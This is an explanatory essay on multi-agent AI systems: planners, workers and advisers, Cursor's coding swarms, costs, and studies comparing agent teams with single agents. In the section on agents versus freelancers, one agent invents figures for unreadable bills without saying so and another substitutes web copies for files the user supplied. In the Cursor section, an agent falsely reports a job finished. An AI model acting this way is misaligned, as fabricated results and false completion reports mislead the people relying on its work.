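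Both companies measured themselves, and both gain if customers believe that agents can do research. Anthropic used internal records such as Slack messages. OpenAI had an AI classifier judge which tasks succeeded, and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Outsiders may soon be able to check Anthropic's figures. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to its own employees' access.

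### Agents and people on the same tasks

Independent evidence from other kinds of office work is less favourable to agents. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared people and agents on 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The researchers hired three qualified freelancers for each task, 48 in all, and recorded their screens, keystrokes and mouse movements. Four agent set-ups did the same tasks: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source agent OpenHands with two different models. Programs scored each result at several checkpoints.

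On tasks that both agents and people completed successfully, agents took 88.3% less time. Freelancers charged $24.79 per task on average, and OpenHands cost $0.94 with one model and $2.39 with the other. But the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than people's.

The kind of failure matters as much as the rate. One agent could not read scanned bills, so it invented plausible amounts and put them in a spreadsheet without mentioning it. Another struggled with company reports the user had supplied, and searched the web for other copies. A firm could afford to let a $2 agent attempt every task first if bad results were easy to spot, but invented figures take a lot of work to spot. In the contract job, someone would have to reopen the scanned amendment to discover that the price was made up.

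The agents wrote programs for almost everything, even logos and web pages. This suited tasks such as cleaning a spreadsheet but worked badly for tasks that depend on seeing. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the steps of a job between people and agents. Manus had failed a data analysis task because it could not navigate the folders. When a person gathered the files first, Manus produced a correct spreadsheet, and the analysis went 68.7% faster than when a person did it alone.

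About a quarter of the freelancers chose to use AI. Those who used it for a single step worked 24.3% faster than people without AI, while those who gave it the whole task were 17.7% slower because they spent their time checking and repairing what it produced. Both figures warrant caution because the paper's percentages imply groups of about nine and three people, respectively, and those who handed over whole tasks tended to have less expertise to begin with.

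The agents are also out of date. OpenHands ran on GPT-4o (2024) and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025), and later models have probably narrowed the gap in quality. The advantage in speed and price was already so large that any further increase matters less.

### What developers have built for agents

*Automation's Early Footprint* (2026), by the AI company Cohere, examines the supply of tools across the whole economy. In May 2026, Cohere collected 696,291 tools in the engineers' sense, such as a function that updates a customer record, from seven public directories. It matched each one to the closest task in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, and had a language model judge whether the tool carries out that task from start to finish.

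Only 2.6% did, or about 18,000. They covered about 15% of the recorded tasks that software could perform, and more than a thousand of them matched the same task, which was using software to generate images. Of 923 occupations, 419 had no functions. Many of those are presumably physical jobs, since Wang and colleagues kept only 287 occupations when they searched the same database for computer work.

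The 2.6% figure is a poor measure of how much agents can do. Cohere calls it a floor, because companies build many functions for their own systems and never publish them. The test also excluded functions that handle one step of a larger task, even though agents are meant to combine such steps. However, the count includes published functions regardless of whether anyone uses them or how well they work.

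The functions also cover different kinds of work in different occupations. In computing and healthcare, they tend to cover specialised work, much of which experts already do through software. In legal occupations, they cover routine work, which in the contract job would mean the reading rather than the disputed clauses. In the 65 occupations where Cohere could make the comparison, developers tended to build what experts thought AI could do, regardless of what workers wanted to automate.

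## The view that a strong planner should direct cheaper workers

Some developers think a firm that automates a job with agents should pay for the best model to plan the job and use cheaper ones to carry it out. Planning takes judgement but few tokens. In the contract job, the discrepancy rule and the instructions for the readers might fill three pages. Reading 1,000 contracts takes millions of tokens, but most of the reading needs little judgement once the rule is clear.

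Lehrburger (2026), in *Cost Optimization on the Claude API*, lists what Anthropic charged per million tokens in August 2026. Opus 5 cost $5 for text it read and $25 for text it wrote. Haiku 4.5, the cheapest model on the list, cost $1 and $5. Suppose the planner accounts for a share *f* of all tokens, and the workers' model costs *r* times as much per token as the planner's. The job then costs

f + (1 − f)r

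times what it would cost with the planner's model throughout. If Opus 5 plans with 10% of the tokens and Haiku does the rest, *f* is 0.1, *r* is 0.2 and the job costs 28% as much.

This argument assumes that cheap workers need no more tokens than expensive ones. If wrong turns make them use 1/*r* times as many (here, five times), the saving disappears. Lehrburger therefore advises firms to measure cost per task rather than per token, since a more expensive model may finish in fewer steps. The saving can also be too small to matter. If the contracts average 10,000 tokens each, reading them all costs about $50 with Opus 5 and $10 with Haiku, and no sensible firm would accept more errors to save $40. The argument is stronger for jobs that use billions of tokens.

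Another reason to split the roles would hold even if all models cost the same. A model's context, the text it can take in at once, is limited. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin, who works at the AI programming editor company Cursor, suggests that this is why single agents drift on long jobs. They either concentrate on the details and lose sight of the goal, or keep the goal in view and do the details badly. Splitting the roles keeps detail out of the planner's context and lets each worker use all of its own context on one narrow part of the job. Lin suspects that this separation matters more than running many workers at once.

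### One cycle of planning and work

In the contract job, one cycle might go like this:

1. The planner reads the goal and any limits on time or money, then looks at the material. It might read 20 contracts before deciding anything.
2. It splits the job into parts that depend on one another as little as possible. Grouping the contracts by supplier would keep each contract with its amendments.
3. It writes an assignment for each worker. According to Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), a worker needs an objective, an output format, guidance on which sources and software functions to use, and clear boundaries. Here, that could mean finding the price, dates and discounts for one supplier, returning them in a table with clause numbers, using only the contract folder, and leaving the payments alone.
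4. The workers carry out their assignments in parallel.
5. Each worker returns its table with a note of anything odd. The planner, or a separate verifier, checks it.
6. The planner decides whether the job is finished. If not, it revises the rule or the assignments and sends out the affected contracts again.

The workers use most of the tokens, but the planner's mistakes can do more damage. A planner that leaves discounts out of the assignments spoils every supplier's table, while a worker's misreading spoils only one.

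### Anthropic's research system

In June 2025, Anthropic described the system behind Claude's Research feature, which answers open-ended questions by searching the web and a user's documents. A lead agent analyses the question, writes a plan and saves it outside its context, because the software cuts off any context beyond 200,000 tokens. It then starts subagents, typically three to five at a time. Each one searches, evaluates the results, refines its next search and reports back. The lead agent can start more subagents if the answer has gaps. At the end, a separate agent matches the claims in the report to their sources.

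Anthropic tested a system in which Claude Opus 4 directed cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 agents that did the searching. On the company's own research test, it outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. One task was to find every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The system divided the companies among its agents and found the answers, while the single agent searched one step at a time and failed.

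The team also used far more tokens. Anthropic found that a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a team about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as one agent. The company thinks teams do well mainly because they use more tokens. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. The 90.2% gain may therefore come more from the extra tokens than from good planning. Anthropic reported no comparison at equal token use, so controlled tests of teams are needed to support the gain. It recommended the design for tasks valuable enough to justify the expense, which is a different argument from saving money with cheap workers.

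Delegation was the hardest part to get right. Early versions started 50 subagents for simple questions and searched endlessly for sources that did not exist. When the lead agent gave an instruction as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent looked into the 2021 shortage of car chips while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. Anthropic then required more detailed assignments and set rules for effort: one agent making three to ten searches or other function calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents for a comparison, and more than ten for complex research. Human testers still caught problems that the automated tests missed, such as the agents' preference for pages written to rank highly in search engines over academic papers and personal blogs.

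The lead agent also had to wait for a whole batch of subagents to finish before it could act, so it could not redirect one that had gone wrong. Anthropic advised against using teams where all the agents need the same context or their tasks depend heavily on one another. It put most programming in this category.

### Cursor's experiment with hundreds of agents

Seven months later, Cursor reported running hundreds of agents on a single programming project. Lin writes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that in the first design, every agent had the same role, and a shared file recorded who was doing what. To stop two agents from claiming the same task, each had to lock the file while claiming one. Agents held the lock too long, did not release it or failed while holding it. Twenty agents achieved about as much as two or three would have, because they spent most of their time waiting.

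Cursor then removed the locks. Any agent could read the file, and the software rejected an update only if the file had changed since that agent last read it. This system failed less often, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. No agent took responsibility for the hard problems, so they worked for long periods without making progress.

Giving agents separate roles solved most of this. Planners explored the code, created tasks, and could start other planners for particular areas. Each worker took one task and completed it without dealing with the others. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether to continue, and the next cycle began with a fresh context.

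In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes several designs that failed. In one, a planner fixed the whole plan at the start, so the system moved at the pace of its slowest worker and could not adjust when new problems appeared. In another, a single agent both planned and supervised. It paused at random, started doing the work itself and reported that the job was finished when it wasn't. Cursor concluded that it had given this agent too many duties.

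In Cursor's final design, a planner writes no code. Each worker sends back a report that includes its concerns and any departures from the assignment, and the planner revises its plan as the reports arrive. Cursor dropped the judge because agents were reasonably good at completing their instructions. It also dropped an "integrator", which had checked quality and combined everyone's changes, because hundreds of workers had to queue for it.

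Cursor also stopped requiring every change to be free of errors. Under that rule, a single typo could stall the whole system while dozens of agents tried to fix it. Lin found that a small, steady error rate was tolerable if an agent cleaned up the code before release. This suits software because the error message from a failed compile usually shows where the fault is, whereas a wrong price in a table of contract terms triggers no error message.

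The agents' largest product was a web browser, for which they wrote more than a million lines of code in nearly a week. Outsiders were sceptical at first, partly because the published code was failing its automated checks and lacked build instructions. Cursor soon added the instructions, and Willison (2026) describes, in a post also titled *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, how he followed them and got a working browser window. Google's home page looked mostly right, but its buttons were not styled properly and a huge plus sign floated near one of them. Willison's own site was legible, but one quotation mark was repeated several times. He was impressed, and he took the obvious glitches as a sign that the agents had not simply wrapped an existing browser engine.

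He was probably right about the engine, though Lin later acknowledged that the agents had used some outside code they could have written themselves. In *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, Goldman (2026) called the browser buggy and incomplete and quoted a Cursor engineer who "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today". Cursor later wrote that the browser "fell far short of polished software".

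The browser is decent evidence for separating planners from workers, but not for using cheap workers, because Lin chose models for their skill in each role. He found that GPT-5.2 planned better than GPT-5.1-Codex, although OpenAI had trained the Codex model specifically for programming.

### Rebuilding SQLite with cheaper workers

In July 2026, Cursor tested cheap workers on a task that its earlier system had struggled with. It gave the agents the 835-page manual for SQLite, a widely used database program, and told them to use it to build a working version of the program. The agents had no internet access and could not see the original code or its tests. Cursor scored the results on a hidden suite of millions of database queries with known answers. All four mixes of models it formally tested eventually passed the whole suite, but their costs differed widely. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent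 swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* also gives the costs of two further runs, taken from Cursor's charts.

| Models | Cost | Test result |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 plans, Composer 2.5 works | $1,339 | 100% |
| Grok 4.5 does both | $1,928 | 100% |
| Fable 5 plans, Composer 2.5 works | $2,234 | 100% |
| Opus 4.8 alone | $5,153 | Graded informally |
| GPT-5.5 does both | $10,565 | 100% |
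| Fable 5 alone | $20,057 | Graded informally |

Using Composer as the worker cut the cost by 74% with Opus as the planner and by 89% with Fable. These are the most relevant comparisons, although Cursor drew no conclusions about the quality of the Opus-only and Fable-only runs. The larger gap between GPT-5.5 and the Opus mix is less informative because much of the saving came from using fewer tokens. The Decoder attributes the difference in worker costs almost entirely to pricing, but it also reports that the GPT-5.5 run used 14.7 billion tokens and the Opus mix 2.6 billion.

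Workers used at least 69% of the tokens in every run and more than 90% in most, which fits the argument. But planning still made up about two-thirds of the bill in the Opus mix. Using Fable, a better planner, did not save money. Fable needed far fewer planning tokens than Opus, so its planning cost slightly less despite a price per token about twice as high, but its workers used several times as many tokens as those under Opus. Cursor describes only one run of each mix, so chance may explain the difference, and it has not yet tested every pairing of planner and worker.

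How the agents coordinated seems to have mattered more than which models they used. After four hours, the new system scored between 73% and 85%, depending on the mix of models. The old system, with the same models, scored between 11% and 77%. Under the old system, agents running Grok 4.5 made 68,000 changes in two hours and ran into more than 70,000 conflicts. The new system had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours. Lin found that planners unaware of one another had been building the same thing in different ways. Cursor now requires planners to make design decisions themselves and record them in shared documents, and forbids them from giving the same question to two branches of the project. It also has a neutral agent settle conflicting changes, which brings back part of the integrator's job.

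Cursor had a commercial interest in the result. It makes Composer, and SpaceX, whose AI arm makes Grok, recently bought its parent company. Outsiders also cannot judge the cheap workers' code, because the code Cursor has published comes from the Opus-only run. *Cursor Rewrites SQLite* (2026) found 5,650 tests in that published code, but no way for other programs to connect to the database through SQLite's usual interface and no protection when two programs use the same file.

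It also gives good reasons why the task suited this method. The manual specified in advance what to build, the compiler reported many mistakes immediately, and the queries had definite answers. The contract job has none of these advantages at the start. Once the finance manager settles the discrepancy rule, reading the contracts looks more like the SQLite task, though the firm still has no correct answers to check the results against.

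Better instructions can make up for a weaker model in office work too. Martin (2026), in *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*, describes a test where Claude looked for the cheapest way to handle customer support tickets. Opus 5 got 98.9% of the tickets right at 2.6 cents per ticket, while Sonnet 5 got 88.9% right at 1 cent. Claude then read the failed tickets and added rules for them to the instructions, which raised Sonnet's accuracy to 98.9% at the same cost. Some of that gain came from fitting the rules to those tickets, since Sonnet scored 90.5% on 14 new ones. That still beat the original set-up, an older Opus model run at higher effort, which scored 78.6% on the same 14.

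Martin also suggests a simpler way to save money: use one strong model and run it at a lower effort setting, which controls how much Anthropic's models deliberate and check their work. On CursorBench, a programming test, Fable 5.1 at low effort matched the older Fable 5 at high effort for a third of the cost. Part of that saving came from a price cut, but Martin estimates a saving of about 40% even at the old prices. A firm considering a planner with cheap workers should try this first, because it requires no coordination.

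### The adviser strategy

In April 2026, Anthropic released a feature that reverses this arrangement. A cheaper model runs the whole task and calls a stronger one when it reaches a decision it cannot settle. According to Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026), the stronger model replies with a plan, a correction or a signal to stop. It cannot search the web, edit files or write to the user.

When the worker calls the adviser, Anthropic's software forwards the whole record of the job so far, including the instructions and the results of every step, so the worker doesn't have to explain its problem. The advice is usually 400 to 700 tokens long, or up to 1,800 with the adviser's reasoning. The worker writes everything else, so most of the output is charged at the worker's lower price. The customer may not be able to read the advice, because some advisers, including Opus 5, return it to the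 worker in encrypted form.

Anthropic, which sells both models in each pair, reported these results with Opus 4.6 as the adviser.

| Test | Worker | Score with adviser | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Multilingual (fixing software in nine programming languages, 300 problems) | Sonnet 4.6 | 2.7 percentage points above Sonnet alone | 11.9% below Sonnet alone |
| BrowseComp (1,266 problems) | Sonnet 4.6 | Above Sonnet alone | Below Sonnet alone |
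| BrowseComp | Haiku 4.5 | 41.2%, against 19.7% for Haiku alone | Above Haiku alone, 85% below Sonnet alone |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (89 tasks using typed computer commands) | Sonnet 4.6 | Above Sonnet alone | Below Sonnet alone |

Adding a second, more expensive model can lower the total cost if a good plan saves the worker many steps. But in the comparison on SWE-bench Multilingual, Sonnet alone used its "thinking" mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning first, while Sonnet with an adviser had thinking turned off and received special coding instructions. Some of the saving may have come from turning off thinking.

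Haiku's gain on BrowseComp is much larger and harder to dismiss. Haiku with an adviser still scored 29% lower than Sonnet alone, so the pairing suits a firm that runs many searches and can tolerate some failures. These results compare each pair only with Sonnet or Haiku alone, so they do not show how close the pairs came to Opus, though Anthropic advertised "near Opus-level intelligence". The benefit of an adviser shrinks as the worker's ability approaches the adviser's.

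### Splitting the job and knowing when to ask

A planner can assign parts of a job only if it can see in advance where to divide it. This was easy for the S&P 500 question, where each company was a separate search. It was harder for the browser, and Cursor's fixed plan failed because things kept coming up that the planner had not foreseen. Letting the planner revise the plan helps, but each revision can waste finished work. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) gives another reason for caution. Developers design a scaffold around assumptions about what its model cannot do, and those assumptions go out of date as models improve. A future model that doesn't drift on long jobs would need a planner less, although a cheap worker would still save money.

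The adviser strategy doesn't require dividing the job, but it relies on the worker to notice when it needs help. Anthropic's manual for the feature, *Advisor tool*, says that workers tend to consult the adviser too rarely on coding tasks. Anthropic tried adding a reminder if the worker had not asked for advice by its second turn. This raised Haiku's success rate by about 7 percentage points, made no measurable difference to Sonnet and slightly lowered the rate for Opus. On tasks where the worker would normally first ask at the seventh turn or later, performance was 3 to 4 points lower with a reminder at the second, probably because the adviser had little information by then.

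Another remedy takes the decision away from the worker. Anthropic wrote a rule that the worker must consult the adviser before it first changes any file, even by one line. The rule is worded as "a checkpoint, not a difficulty judgment". A close variant raised Haiku's success rate on coding by about 7.5 points, but a test on web research showed a loss of about 4 points. With Opus as the worker, it helped on tasks where Opus had asked too rarely but led to needless consultations elsewhere, and the overall effect was roughly nil. The newer Chinese edition of the manual, Anthropic's *顧問工具*, keeps this advice and specifies that the Haiku results come from Haiku 4.5. They may not hold for Haiku 5.5, which the manual now also covers.

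An adviser that workers must consult before they begin is close to being a planner. Cursor's planners also act partly as advisers, because workers report their concerns to them. A firm could therefore combine the two arrangements. For the contracts, a strong model could write the assignments, and cheap models could do the reading and send disputed clauses back to it.

Neither arrangement catches an error that the worker does not notice. In the comparison of agents with freelancers, one agent invented amounts for unreadable bills. It would not have asked an adviser for help, and a planner would have received a table with every cell filled in. A fixed rule can catch some of these cases without relying on the worker to ask for help. For example, ordinary software can detect that a scanned contract contains no readable text and send it to a stronger model or a person. A misread rebate clause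 would still go undetected unless somebody checked a sample of the finished contracts.

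## Whether a team of agents does better than one agent

A firm could do without planners and advisers by giving the whole job to one agent. The case for this is that an agent makes many small decisions it never writes down. When it passes work to another agent, its message leaves most of them out, so the second agent has to guess what they were.

Suppose a contract offers a 2% discount for payment within 30 days but doesn't say whether the 30 days run from the invoice or from delivery. The worker reading it assumes the invoice, while another worker, reading a later contract with the same supplier, assumes delivery. Both return "2%, 30 days", and the planner cannot tell that they mean different things. A single agent that had read both contracts would probably have interpreted the discount the same way in both.

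Yan (2025), a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, made this argument about programming in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. In his example, agents build a copy of the phone game Flappy Bird. One subagent builds a background in the style of Super Mario Bros., another builds a bird that doesn't match it, and the orchestrator has to reconcile them. My Weird Prompts' *Making Multi-Agent AI Actually Work* gives his principle as "Actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions carry bad results." jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), a write-up of a session with Yan, compares the problem to a game of telephone.

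Yan's remedy, according to a summary titled *Cognition / Devin*, is for agents to share the full record of their work instead of single messages. But if every agent reads every other agent's record, each has about as much text in its context as one agent doing the whole job would have had, which removes much of the benefit of splitting the job.

*The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) describes how a subagent's full transcript can crowd a planner's context. Garg, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, had four subagents reworking one codebase in Claude Code. Three of them took about 12, 7 and 5.5 minutes, so running them in parallel saved roughly half the time. Then he had the orchestrator check on the others. The software loaded a subagent's entire transcript, tens of thousands of tokens, into the orchestrator's context, and did so again at a second check. He paid for those tokens once,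 but the text stayed in the context and competed for the model's attention in every later decision.

Two of Garg's subagents were also working on the same part of the code, and each had to learn its structure separately. He concluded that tasks needing the same knowledge should usually stay with one agent. He still favours subagents for the reason Lin gave, that they keep detail out of the planner's context, provided they return only what the planner needs. His evidence comes from one session, and the ranking of its costs came from the orchestrator's own report.

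A single agent has a similar problem on a long job. At 10,000 tokens each, 1,000 contracts come to 10 million tokens, 50 times the limit at which Anthropic's 2025 research system cut off its context. An agent that fills its context has to summarise its work and continue from the summary, which can leave out unstated decisions just as a message to another agent can. Yan's argument is therefore strongest for jobs that fit in one context.

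Yan (2026) revised his advice in *Multi-Agents* ten months after his essay, and Cognition announced that "the landscape is different". According to the blog gu-log, the new rule is that only one agent writes, while the others contribute information and judgement. Cognition uses three such arrangements. A reviewer reads Devin's code without having seen how Devin wrote it, a model from another developer gives advice on hard problems, and a managing agent divides large jobs among several Devins. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs per proposed change, 58% of them severe. ZenML, a software company, reports in a case study that the managed teams handle week-long tasks, but that training models to delegate and communicate well remains difficult. These are Cognition's own results, and the number of bugs found does not show how many the reviewer missed.

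The revision keeps most of the original argument. Agents that write to the same program can make conflicting decisions, while agents that only read cannot damage each other's work. The contract job is mostly reading, so it suits a team better than the Flappy Bird job does, provided one agent or person is responsible for the discrepancy rule.

### Five ways to arrange agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. The planners and workers that Anthropic and Cursor built are closest to the centralised kind. The last two columns give averages over the whole study. A turn is one round of reasoning and response.

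| Form | How it works | In the contract job | Turns | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | One agent does everything in one loop. | One agent reads every contract. | 7.2 | 46.6% |
| Independent | Agents work without contact, and software joins their results without comparing them. | Five readers return five tables, and a program stacks them. | 11.4 | 37.0% |
| Centralised | An orchestrator assigns the parts and checks the results. Workers communicate only with it. | A planner sends out suppliers and queries odd results. | 27.7 | 46.3% |
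| Decentralised | All the agents exchange messages in rounds of debate until they settle on an answer. | The readers agree among themselves how to treat rebates. | 26.1 | 47.7% |
| Hybrid | An orchestrator directs the work, and workers can also message one another. | A planner assigns suppliers, and readers ask each other about shared clauses. | 44.3 | 45.2% |

On average, three kinds of team did about as well as one agent, and the independent team did clearly worse. But the results differed greatly from task to task.

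### The results on six benchmarks

The researchers, from Google and MIT, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They ran each model in all five forms on six benchmarks, except that Anthropic withdrew one model before the last two benchmarks, which left 260 configurations. Every form had the same prompts, software functions and amount of computing, so the members of a team had to share what a single agent had to itself.

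The changes in this table are relative to the single agent's score. On financial analysis, for example, a rise from 34.9% to 63.1% is a relative gain of 80.8%, or 28 percentage points.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (work of a junior financial analyst) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts across websites) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
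| WorkBench (common office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench (typed computer commands) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| PlanCraft (making objects in the game Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

On web search and office tasks, decentralised teams did best, beating a single agent by 9.2% and 5.6% respectively. On PlanCraft, every form of team did worse than a single agent, and even the best form, the hybrid, did 39.1% worse. Averaged over all the benchmarks and team forms, teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent.

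The records of individual runs explain the extremes. To assess a company merger, one agent could study regulatory news while another read the company's filings and a third looked at the effect on operations. None of them needed the others' results, and the orchestrator combined the findings. A single agent had to study these topics one after another and covered none of them in depth. On PlanCraft, by contrast, a single agent made a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone and crafting the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Only the third job was necessary, and the messages between agents used tokens they needed for reasoning.

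The paper's account of the equal token budget isn't fully consistent. It reports an equal number of reasoning tokens, about 4,800 per trial, but also reports that the single agent had three times as many successes per token as the centralised team, even though the two succeeded about equally often. The budget probably leaves out some of the tokens that agents used for messages. If so, the teams had more tokens than the single agent, which makes their losses more convincing and their gain in finance less convincing.

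The trials were also short. At 4,800 reasoning tokens, a single agent was probably rarely close to filling its context, and running out of context is a main reason to use a team on a long job. The study is good evidence about tasks that fit in one agent's context, but it provides little evidence about a week of programming or 10 million tokens of contracts.

It also tested teams working together on one problem. A firm that gives 1,000 separate contracts to 1,000 copies of a contract-reading agent doesn't need the copies to cooperate, so the PlanCraft results aren't evidence against doing that.

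### Whether teams stop helping above 45%

Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents makes results worse once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This is plausible because if one agent already gets 90% of tasks right, a team can fix at most the other 10%, and misunderstandings between its members can spoil some of the 90%.

The figure comes from a regression, a formula fitted to all 260 results. With every quantity measured in standard deviations from its average, the effect of adding agents is

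0.040 − 0.236 × (the single agent's success rate)

This reaches zero when the single agent's success rate is 0.17 standard deviations above average, which the paper converts to about 45%. But the 0.040 is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the 0.236 were exact, the zero point could lie anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below average to 0.7 above.

The paper calls this ceiling its most robust finding, which overstates the evidence. When the researchers accounted for similarities among results from the same benchmark, the 0.236 was no longer statistically significant. The link between a single agent's success and success in general remained significant, but that may only mean that easy tasks are easy for single agents and teams alike. The two benchmarks on software and typed commands provide better support. On these, the 45% rule correctly predicted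 whether a team would help in 15 of 16 cases, though each case rested on only 20 tasks.

The benchmark averages fit the rule only loosely. Decentralised teams gained a little on office tasks, where the single agent scored well above 45%, and centralised teams lost on typed commands, where it scored well below that. A firm should expect less from a team when one agent already does well, but shouldn't treat 45% as a cut-off.

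### What "17.2 times the errors" measures

According to the study, independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, and centralised teams, where an orchestrator checks the results, only 4.4 times. My Weird Prompts is wrong to present these figures as error rates, because the single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks and either multiple of that would exceed 100%.

The amplification figures come from an analysis of the tokens in each run and estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. The difference in final results was far smaller. Independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks, about 1.2 times the single agent's rate, and centralised teams failed on 53.7%, almost the same as the single agent. The amplification figures on their own also did not help to predict success once the regression included the other coordination measures.

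Checking did reduce factual mistakes. Teams that compared or reviewed their results made 22.7% fewer on average than the single agent, while independent teams made 4.6% more. One result goes against Yan's argument. Single agents forgot or ignored something already established in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, but centralised teams did so in only 8.3%, apparently because the orchestrator restored the missing information. Failures specific to teams, such as misread messages, occurred in 1.8% of cases for centralised teams and 12.4% for hybrid teams, which had the most complicated messaging.

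### What the study can predict

The regression has a cross-validated R² of 0.373, meaning that when the researchers fitted the formula to some configurations and applied it to others, it accounted for about 37% of the variation in success. A version that used only the model's general ability, the number of software functions and the number of agents reached 0.360. Adding all the measures of messages, overhead and error raised this by only 0.013, so the study is weak evidence that those measures matter.

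The formula also picked the best of the five forms for 87% of the configurations that weren't used to fit it. Choosing at random would be right 20% of the time, and a formula based only on the models' ability was right 54% of the time. However, the held-out configurations came from the same six benchmarks as the rest. A fairer comparison than random choice would be a rule based on how teams had already done on each benchmark. Teams do well on Finance-Agent and badly on PlanCraft, for example, and anyone who had seen this could guess well for another model on either. When the researchers left out a whole benchmark, the formula predicted success rates on it poorly.

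The 87% is therefore some evidence that a form that suits one model on a task will suit another model on the same task. It is much weaker evidence that the formula's advice will hold for a new kind of job, such as checking contracts. The finding about how tasks divide is more useful for a new job, because the firm can see whether one part has to wait for another.

### Speed and the number of agents

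A team of agents may finish sooner than one agent even if its work is no better. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave teams of one to five agents coding jobs with 20 parts each in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*. In the most parallel jobs, 18 parts were independent of one another. In the mixed jobs, ten parts formed a chain, each waiting for the one before. In the most serial jobs, 16 parts depended on one another. The researchers assigned the parts in advance, so the agents had little to coordinate.

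Amdahl's law, which Gwern applied to human approval, also limits how much faster a team can be than one agent. If 90% of the work can run in parallel, five agents can be at most 3.6 times as fast as one. If only 20% can, the limit is 1.2 times. Teams typically ran about 2.2 times as fast as one agent on the most parallel jobs, well below the limit, and gained almost no speed on the most serial ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closer to the limit than GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash.

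Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, varied the number of agents building web applications from one to 32. Tokens per agent were lowest at about eight agents, which the researchers treat as the most efficient team size. But total tokens, which the firm pays for, rose with every increase in team size. Tokens per agent can fall simply because more agents share the fixed work of planning, so the low figure at eight isn't a reason to use eight agents.

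### How many independent opinions a team provides

Several agents can also answer the same question and go with the majority. This works well if their mistakes are unrelated, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) measure this problem in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* using an effective team size, the number of fully independent agents that would supply as much information as the actual team. The title refers to Max Ringelmann, a French engineer who found that people pulling a rope together each pulled less hard than they did alone.

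If *N* is the number of agents and *ρ* the correlation between their answers, the effective team size is

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Ten agents count as ten with no correlation, but as 1.8 with a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, no number of agents can count as more than two, because the formula approaches 1/*ρ* as the team grows. Additional agents keep adding much information only if the correlation falls as the team grows. The paper models this by setting *ρ* to *cN*^(−*β*), where *c* and *β* are constants the researchers estimate from small teams. If *β* is zero, the effective size can never exceed 1/*c*.

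The main tests used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, in teams of up to 30. The agents answered alone, then revised their answers twice after reading everyone else's. On hard multiple-choice questions, the effective size never rose above about 1.2, so 30 debating agents gave hardly more variety than one. Their answers already had a correlation of about 0.97 before they read each other's. On mathematics problems, debating teams levelled off at 1.8, while agents that only reconsidered their own answers reached about six. Even six overstates the variety, because different wrong numbers count towards it. When the researchers considered only whether answers were right or wrong, the effective size of the mathematics teams also reached a fixed ceiling under every condition.

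The researchers also ran a placebo in which agents saw answers to unrelated questions instead of other agents' answers. On the mathematics problems, these agents improved about as much as agents that reread their own work. Reconsidering an answer raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points, and accuracy with debate was no more than 3 points higher or lower. One agent told to check its answer could therefore get most of the benefit usually credited to debate.

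Mixing models from different developers was the only change that raised the ceiling. A firm that wants a second reading of a disputed clause should probably get it from a different model, as Cognition does with its outside adviser. These results come mostly from small models and concern agents that duplicate one another's work. Five readers who take 200 contracts each are dividing the work, so their effective size matters only if someone wants to check their answers.

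### Whether agents follow the plan

A planner is useful only if its workers do what the plan says. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models follow their own plans, using three open models on four benchmarks. Each model wrote a plan, then received it as text and worked on the task in an ordinary agent loop. A program checked whether the run included every planned step in the planned order, with extra steps allowed in between.

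The paper's headline figure is that 22% to 45% of runs on three of the benchmarks kept the structure of their plan, although for one model on SWE-bench the figure was 12%. On the fourth benchmark, WebArena, the range was 42% to 68%. Runs were least likely to keep long plans. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, they kept 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, 5% to 21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones.

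On a sample of 100 runs, the checking program agreed only weakly with two human judges, though the judges agreed with each other about as weakly. Leaving the plan isn't always a mistake. One model succeeded on 48% of the ALFWorld tasks but kept to its plan in only 27% of runs, so at least a fifth of its runs succeeded after departing from the plan.

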